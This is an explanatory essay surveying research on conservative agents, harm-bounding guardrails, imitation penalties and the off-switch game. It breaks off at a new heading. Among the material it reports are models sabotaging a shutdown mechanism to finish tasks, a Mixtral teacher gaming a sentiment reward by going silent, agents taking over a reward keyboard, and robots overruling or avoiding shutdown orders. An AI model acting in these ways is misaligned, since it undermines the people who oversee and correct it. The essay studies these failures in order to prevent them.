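In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give a worst-case agent a mentor who chooses an action for it whenever it asks. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its requests become rare. They also prove that it probably never causes certain kinds of disaster, including ones nobody has described to it.

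The agent starts with a list of world-models. Each one gives the probability of every observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The agent also has a list of policies the mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities on both lists by Bayes' rule.
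2. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designers choose.
3. It values each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, as in maximin, and finds the policy with the highest value. Call that value Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world. Call this X.
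5. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

### Two models of a new piece of software

Suppose the department's assistant chooses each month between its usual method and new software. It has two world-models, Sound and Flawed. The usual method earns 0.6 a month in both. The software earns 0.9 a month in Sound, which has a probability of 70%, and 0.1 in Flawed. Each month counts 99% as much as the month before.

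| Policy | Sound | Flawed | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the software | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Try it once, keep it if it works | 0.9 | 0.595 | 0.81 | 0.595 |
| Always use the usual method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With β at 60%, the assistant considers only Sound and starts using the software. At 90%, it considers both models and keeps to the usual method. It also rejects a month-long trial of the software, which an expected-value agent would run.

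The mentor makes up for this. Suppose Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the assistant thinks the head of department is equally likely to always use the software or never use it. 35% of the time, the assistant draws Sound and a head who uses the software. X is then 0.9 and Y is 0.6, so it asks the mentor when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. Overall, it asks about once every 19 months.

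If the head then uses the software, one month's result shows which model is true, and the assistant can use the software too if it works. If the head sticks to the usual method, the assistant has no further reason to ask. It will earn 0.6 a month forever, as the head does, even if the software works.

### As good as the mentor, in the end

Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem holds for any β between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the agent's expected future reward is, in the limit, at least as high as what the mentor's policy would earn from the same position. The probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's real policy, each with positive probability, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

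The true model has to be on the list because the proof relies on the most probable models eventually matching its predictions about the results of the agent's behaviour. If the true model were missing, every model the agent considers might be wrong about the same danger, and the worst case over those models would not include that danger.

The phrase "from the same position" weakens the result. If the assistant wrecks the department's records in its first month, so that nobody can earn more than 0.1 afterwards, it can match the mentor by earning 0.1. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter note that total losses cannot be bounded in general environments, because any untried action might be a trap.

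### Events that have never happened

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has not happened yet, such as the assistant deleting the department's archive. Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. Now imagine a copy of that model that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. Let c be the copy's prior probability divided by w. Then, with probability at least

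1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

the agent will never be the one that makes E happen for the first time.

The proof relies on no evidence counting against the copy until E happens, so the copy stays c times as probable as the true model until then. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action, or asks the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero. The only risk is that misleading evidence makes the true model, and the copy with it, too improbable to be included. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%.

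Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. But the agent's list must include the copy, so Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains every model that runs within certain time and memory limits, and that a program can check for E within similar limits.

Suppose the true model has a prior of 1% and the copy is a tenth as probable as the true model. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be at least 99.999%. If the mentor acts alone for a while first, and the evidence raises the true model's probability to 50%, then a β of 99.95% is enough.

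The agent must be far more cautious to avoid events that are hard to describe. If a program needs 1,000 extra bits to recognise E, and each bit halves the prior, β has to be within about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ of 1. The agent will then also avoid every harmless or beneficial new event that is as easy to describe, unless the mentor causes it first.

The theorem also covers tampering with the reward, if that has never happened before. Cohen and Hutter explain informally why pessimism helps here. In one world-model, reward is the number someone types at a keyboard, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the evidence equally well until the agent takes over the keyboard. Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 in both models, while taking over the keyboard is worth 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the keyboard model has a probability of 80%, an agent that averages over the models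 will take over the keyboard, for an expected value of 0.82. A pessimistic agent that considers both models will keep working, because the worst case is 0.7 for working and 0.1 for taking over the keyboard.

### What the mentor has to get right

The theorem does not cover disasters the mentor causes while in control. It also stops applying once E has happened, so a mentor who deletes one archive may teach the agent that deleting archives is acceptable.

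Even if a mentor would be safe working alone, an agent that learns from that mentor may not be. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does, whatever the value of β. An outside observer watching the mentor alone would probably never become 99% sure that the choices favour heads, but an observer watching the agent is certain to become that sure eventually.

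This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which allows E to happen on the mentor's turn. Together, the two results imply that if β is high, the mentor will probably make the final choice that convinces the observer, which is a single, ordinary "heads". A mentor may therefore need to notice what the agent's earlier actions have set up, as well as avoid doing harm directly.

### Why nobody can run the agent exactly

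To calculate exact posterior probabilities, the agent would have to sum over infinitely many world-models, and it would also have to plan infinitely far ahead. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it examines every possible future up to some horizon. If each month counts for 99% as much as the one before, and the agent's values must be accurate to within 0.01, it has to look 459 months ahead. With only two actions and two possible results each month, that makes about 10²⁷⁶ futures.

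The agent is practical only when its list of models is very simple, and that simplicity makes realizability less plausible. Cohen and Hutter present it as a guide for designing approximations.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar method to check another system's proposed actions. Their guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm, and rejects the action if the limit is too high. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The committee could outvote that member, but its highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

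Including implausible theories would make this limit useless, so the guardrail leaves some out. It keeps a theory only if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and every other theory at least as probable. Suppose four theories assess one action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
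| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is 6.2%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only A and B and sets the limit at 2%, which is less cautious than averaging. With α = 0.05 it also keeps C, and the limit rises to 40%. With α = 0.01 it keeps all four, and the limit is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always includes the true theory, so its limit is never too low. If the true theory has a prior of 10% and the designers want 90% confidence, α must be below 0.01. In the example, the guardrail would then reject the action unless the designers accepted a 90% chance of harm.

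A second bound applies when all observations are independent draws from one distribution. After enough data, designers can base the bound on the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which here is C. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns breaks the independence assumption.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose one of ten levers. Any reward above a certain threshold blew up the machine. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. With large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that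 had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

These results give little reason to prefer the new guardrail when the prior is right and the agent can calculate its posterior, as in this test. Its advantage is that its guarantee holds even if the true theory is improbable, as long as it is not excluded. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the estimate of harm.

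*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a guardrail to a system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04. People set the safety criterion in ordinary language, and the system keeps a posterior over its possible meanings. The paper notes that withholding a prediction can itself be risky, and that an agent would need a cautious default action instead.

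### Asking for help without a prior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian prior with an assumption about similar cases. If the mentor chose an action in one case, taking that action in another case raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's choices.

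This assumption is not enough by itself. They prove that even if the mentor is perfectly safe, an agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their proof, the possible cases fall into many small groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent can't ask about every group, so it has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

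The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent imitates the mentor, but asks whenever its chosen action has no nearby precedent among the mentor's answers. Suppose L is 0.1 and the agent asks whenever the nearest precedent is more than 0.01 away. A wrong choice then adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so 20 wrong choices add at most 0.02. With a suitable choice of distance, both the total extra risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the number of steps grows.

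*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately, so an agent that wrecks the archive in its first month gets no credit for then doing as well as anyone could. This closes the gap in Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem.

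Their agent also never uses rewards, so it has no proxy to exploit. The same guarantee holds for every reward function that scores each step between 0 and 1, including the true utility if it has that form. But the agent only imitates the mentor, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to do better. Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better because it pursues a reward, but that reward may be only a proxy.

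The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe each case, the agent's average shortfall and the fraction of steps on which it asks both shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% takes 10⁸ steps when n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ when n is 10. It takes this many steps because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of cases. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

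The algorithm still partly relies on realizability, because the agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The agent also has to measure the distance between cases perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of off-distribution inputs. The paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the usual penalty for moving a language model away from its original version may not keep a capable agent's behaviour close to a person's, even if the original is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people.

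Suppose a person would never delete the department's archive, but the imitator has too little data to rule out deletion and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that always deletes the archive has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator of only log 100, or about 4.6 nats, even though its divergence from the person is infinite. A quantilizer that uses this imitator as its base distribution has the same weakness, because its guarantee depends on the imitator's distribution rather than the person's.

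Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty by waiting for any simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first day the office temperature passes 40 degrees. For each model of the person, the imitator also assigns some probability to a variant that behaves identically until that day and then maximises the agent's proxy. Before the event, no evidence can favour the original model over the variant. If the variant takes 30 more bits to describe, a simplicity prior makes it about a billion times less probable than the original. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises its proxy therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

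The same kind of untested copy made Cohen and Hutter's agent safe, because that agent considered the worst case and so gave the copy's warning full weight. In this case, the imitator averages, so it gives the copy a small probability, and the agent makes use of that probability when it optimises.

More training data helps surprisingly little. It rules out variants that depend on events that have already happened, but there are always events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

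They also tested a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher in conversations with a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher used much of the allowed divergence early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward. Once this began, the original model predicted that it would continue, so the teacher could stay silent with almost no further divergence.

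With an allowance of 10 nats, the teacher moved partway towards silence. A policy with that allowance can always do something that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations consist of a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

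The experiment supports only part of the theory. The imitator, Mixtral, is not explicitly Bayesian, and the teacher didn't wait for an unprecedented event. But the teacher did find a simple behaviour that people would rarely show and to which the imitator still assigned some probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the person being imitated.

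| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the archive | 90% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Copy it | 10% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| Delete it | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 84%, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 16% of the time. If the true model of the person is among the three, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person. An agent with a finite limit on this divergence can never delete the archive.

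Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that its members cover every important possibility.

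## The off-switch game

Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to its mentor because its rules require it. An ordinary expected-value maximiser has no such rule, and if its goal is fixed, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

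Suppose the department's assistant has a plan that is worth U to the head of department. The head knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can do one of three things:

- Act: it carries out the plan without giving the head a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off: the result is worth 0.
- Defer: it proposes the plan and waits. The head either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

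### What deferring gains

A fully rational head lets the plan go ahead if U is positive and switches the assistant off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Without the head, the assistant has to make the same choice whatever U is, and the most it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. So the gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from deferring to the human can never be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

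Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, with an expected value of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

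Good's 1967 theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, has a similar proof. Before an agent hears an answer, it has to choose one action for all cases. Afterwards it can choose the best action for each answer, so its expected utility is at least as high as any single action could give. In the off-switch game, the answer is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive.

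The assistant has to treat that decision as evidence about U. If it expected lightning to stop it 10% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × E[U], so acting at once would be better whenever E[U] is positive.

How much deferring gains depends on how uncertain the assistant is. If U is normal with a positive mean m and standard deviation σ, the gain is

σφ(m/σ) − mΦ(−m/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−m/σ) is the probability that the plan is harmful. Suppose m is 0.5. With σ = 1, the plan has a 31% chance of being harmful and loses 0.64 on average if it is, so the gain is about 0.20. With σ = 0.25, the chance of harm is 2.3% and the average loss is 0.09, so the gain is only about 0.002.

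A very small loss from asking is then enough to end deference. If each request takes up some of the head's time, worth 0.01, the assistant stops asking once σ falls below about a third, so it asks when σ is 1 but not when it is 0.25.

### Russell's case

Russell bases a general proposal for AI assistants on this reasoning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists its three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

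This approach is attractive because designers don't have to write down the right goal or add a special rule about shutdown. Such a machine would let people switch it off because their desire to do so is evidence that its plan is bad by the only standard it has. Neth notes that this argument applies even if the machine is highly confident that its plan is good. Russell considers the off switch the core of the control problem, partly because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways.

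*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three of the argument's assumptions: the game happens only once, the human is rational, and human feedback is free. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and a corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that resists correction.

### When the head makes mistakes

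Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss human error. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

For a normal belief about U with mean m and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring is

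σ² × S − |m| × C.

Here S is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, so it measures how well the human's decisions track the plan's value. C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero and the robot cannot gain anything by deferring.

Suppose the head sees U plus a normally distributed error and approves the plan if the sum is positive. The table shows the gain from deferring when m is 0.5.

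| Standard deviation of the head's error | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.187 | −0.013 |
| 1 | 0.084 | −0.135 |
| 2 | −0.032 | −0.189 |

The assistant stops deferring when the standard deviation of the head's error exceeds about 1.7 if σ is 1, or about 0.12 if σ is 0.25.

This calculation depends on the assistant's belief about the head's errors. If her judgement is perfect but the assistant thinks her errors have a standard deviation of 2, it will act without asking even when σ is 1, and give up an expected gain of 0.198.

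Designers could try to prevent this by making the assistant more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but that can make it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports σ = 0.25, the head's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the designers set σ to 1. The assistant will then defer, and lose 0.135 on average each time. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

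*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. If the robot has tested some software and the human hasn't, she may reasonably veto a plan that she would approve if she had seen the results. Letting the two communicate never reduces what they can achieve together, but if they can exchange only limited information, the robot may defer less than it would with no communication.

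### What obedience costs

Complete obedience also has a drawback if people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is about a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. The robot treats past orders as evidence about the human's preferences. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and the human is not perfectly rational, acting on the posterior mean of those preferences yields more reward on average than following every order.

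Suppose the head keeps choosing between short papers and a long project, and the better option for her is always worth 1 more than the other. She follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so she orders the better option 73% of the time. An obedient assistant loses an average of 0.27 per decision compared with always taking the better option. An assistant that learns from her orders will eventually take the better option every time, which means disobeying 27% of her orders.

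The less rational the human is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her. But the robot also takes longer to learn her preferences, because her orders are noisier evidence of them.

The result can reverse when the model is wrong. For example, the assistant that didn't know the busy head tended to approve whatever was on top of the pile became wrongly certain that she valued the number of papers. It would choose short papers every time, whereas an obedient assistant would at least produce the long project 22% of the time.

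Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features, giving some robots models with too few features and others models with too many. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right model, and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

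To see why missing features cause disobedience, suppose the assistant's model includes only number and depth, and it can raise both by one, lower both by one, or change nothing. The head orders it to change nothing because either change would disrupt students' training, which the model leaves out. If value is a weighted sum of number and depth, changing nothing is never the single best plan, whatever the weights. The assistant therefore treats the order as a mistake and disobeys. It could treat an order to shut down as a mistake for the same reason.

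Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of those orders it would have followed based on its model if each had been its only evidence. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

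The test works for a robot that uses the single best-fitting estimate of the human's preferences, because it follows a first order whenever any weights could justify it. A robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey even a first order because of its prior. Unlike the best-fit robot, it also acts differently depending on how rational it thinks the human is. Milli and colleagues conclude that the posterior-mean robot, though optimal in theory, may be the less safe of the two when its model is wrong, and that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

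### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

An off switch is mainly useful when something else has gone wrong, and the same fault may stop the agent from respecting the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky plan is worth either 2 or −50.

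In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. It then prefers that plan whatever it believes about θ, so nothing it learns from the human can change its choice. The 5% chance that the robot has the error and θ is 1 contributes −2.5 to the expected value of using the robot. The other cases can't offset this, because each is worth at most 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also prefers the risky plan to being off. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't extend to the sign.

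If designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe plan and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the human can press the switch if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well. Designers could instead set the reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing, but then the robot will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

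Carey's worked examples all use a sign error, but Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. In the hotel example, suppose Rob's prior for the hotel's value is uniform from 10 to 90, so Rob is certain that Alice wants it. If Rob thinks there is a 1% chance that she will refuse by mistake, the expected value is 49.5 for asking and 50 for booking, so Rob books the hotel even if Alice would hate it.

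The test for missing features can also fail. In another of Carey's examples, a robot's model does not distinguish a good action from a bad one, and whenever the robot chooses either, it performs the bad one. During the initial period, the human keeps ordering the good action. The robot predicts these orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

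Carey grants that the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues holds when the prior and reward function contain no errors. But designers who were sure of that would have little need for an off switch. Carey would prefer a small module that people can verify separately and that shuts the system down even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks that designers could build this into a system that learns human values, but doesn't show how.

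### Hearing a refusal and overruling it

Neth raises a problem that arises even without a programming error. Take the case where the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, and suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. She might say "no" by accident, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. If Rob must do what the answer indicates, asking is worth

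40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring when ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Good's theorem still holds here, but it gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, not to obey her, because it covers an agent that remains free to choose after hearing the answer. With ε at 2%, there is still a 16% chance that Alice wants the hotel after she refuses it. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. If Rob could decide after hearing her answer, it would book the hotel even if she refused.

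If the hotel's value ranges from −40 to 60, Rob would keep deferring until Alice's error rate, ε, reached about 31%. Neth agrees that Rob may overrule Alice when it has good reason to, provided its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers can't specify the right goal, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. If the true range is −40 to 60 but Rob assumes −10 to 90, Rob will book without asking even if it believes Alice errs only 2% of the time. If she never errs, this loses 8 on average compared with deferring.

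Neth also objects that an agent may not want to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An ambiguity-averse agent can refuse free information, as in the example of the coin and the ball from urn II. So can an agent that follows the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

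In one version of that theory, a gamble is worth its worst result, plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, and that Alice's answer is right 70% of the time.

- Booking without asking scores −1 + 0.8² × 2 = 0.28.
- After a refusal, the chance that the hotel is good falls to 63%, and booking scores about −0.2. Rob would therefore respect the refusal.
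- Asking has a 6% chance of ending in −1 and a 56% chance of ending in 1, and otherwise ends in 0. It scores −1 + 0.94² + 0.56², or about 0.20.

Rob therefore books without asking, because it would act on a refusal and, by its current beliefs, a mistaken refusal is too likely.

An agent may also doubt its own reasoning. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. In the case with the range −10 to 90, suppose Alice never errs but Rob thinks it has a 2% chance of processing her answer backwards. Asking is then worth 39.7, so Rob again books without asking.

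Even if such cases are rare, Neth argues, a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. Russell gives the example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no reason to assume that failures to defer would be very rare, since misleading signals about preferences seem common. These cases refute the claim that a machine uncertain about human preferences will always defer, but they don't show how often a well-designed machine would fail to.

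### The game with messages

In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In February 2025, Benavoli and colleagues added a stage in which the robot learns from what people tell it. In their example, the human sends a list of comparisons between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot works out a posterior over the human's taste. The robot can then cook a new recipe, keep the human's usual one, or let the human choose between the two. The human's judgement of each recipe includes a random error. The table shows what they prove about deferring.

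| | Robot certain of the human's taste | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | As good as the best alternative | Always optimal |
| Human errs | Never optimal | Depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

If answering the robot lowers utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. An uncertain robot defers if the gain from deferring is larger than that loss.

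Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate people's utility with a model that gives only a single prediction. They ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that used a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that used any of three approximations to the posterior sometimes did, at similar rates. But the theorem already implies that a robot with no uncertainty won't defer to a human who errs. The simulations show that rough approximations can be enough to make a robot defer. They don't test what happens when the robot's prior is wrong, because the simulated tastes came from the kind of distribution that the robots assumed.

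The theorems similarly assume that the human and the robot both know the true prior. Benavoli and colleagues say that this is unlikely in practice, and leave the effect of the prior to future work. They therefore don't answer Carey or Neth on this point.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who cannot distinguish two options whose values are close, and who then accepts either. If the robot defers, this human returns both options as a set, with a small penalty for imprecision. A cautious robot defers if the worse option is good enough, and a less cautious robot defers if the better one is. Benavoli and colleagues again conclude that uncertainty is necessary for deference, but their result is slightly weaker, because even a certain robot loses nothing by deferring when the options are far enough apart for the human to tell which is better.

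They also show that people have no incentive to lie to a robot that shares their goal. This partly addresses Neth's worry about strategic lies, but it doesn't cover self-deception or misheard answers.

### Incomparable options and absolute priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that some apparent mistakes come from the way developers collect preferences. People usually have to say which of two answers is better, even if they find them incomparable.

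Suppose short papers score 1 for number and 0 for depth, and the long project scores the reverse. When the head has to choose, the weight she puts on number varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. She picks the short papers whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. Neither choice is a mistake, but an assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her choices of the long project as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her.

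As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues let people have incomplete preferences, so they can say that neither option is better, and have the robot learn several utility functions at once. They prove that if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, the utility functions never all rank another option above deferring. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was the best choice, because the robot might find deferring and acting incomparable and would then need another rule to decide between them.

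Schlatter and colleagues tested how language models respond to explicit shutdown orders. The models had several tasks to complete and learned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages. The experiment doesn't test the theory of the off-switch game, because it measured whether models obeyed, not whether uncertainty about people's values makes them ask.

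A robot could get a bonus for obeying shutdown orders. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10. If ignoring an order let the robot complete eleven more tasks, it would gain 110 and lose the bonus of 100, so it would ignore the order. Any finite bonus fails when there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because every obedient plan is then worth infinity and the robot can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

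Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any large one. Benavoli and colleagues propose dropping this property and ranking plans lexicographically. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown order, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. They prove that a robot with this ranking obeys an order to shut down and never shuts itself down against orders, but can still choose the better of two plans that both obey.

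*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks safety objectives above the task. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, where the agent can be shut down or tamper with its own reward.

In both proposals, designers build in a priority on obedience, which gives up part of Russell's original idea that uncertainty alone would give the robot a reason to obey. A strict priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so might refuse to drive anywhere, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown order is easier to handle because its meaning and consequences are fairly clear. But a robot that ranks plans first by the probability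 that it will obey future orders would give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by one in a billion.

Benavoli and colleagues also reply to objections much like Neth's. They argue that approximate Bayesian updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, which may be true but doesn't restore a guarantee that requires exact updating. They accept that an AI might not update on what people tell it, and call this an open issue. Their model leaves out time, and they note that an agent might accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

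## What happens when the agent has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the assistant learns what the head wants only by leaving the decision to her. An assistant that keeps running can also learn by watching her and asking her questions, all while keeping control of its own switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* that a capable agent will prefer to learn this way. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more use for people's guidance. An agent that foresees this already has a reason to resist being shut down.

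### Three possible goals and a hand near the switch

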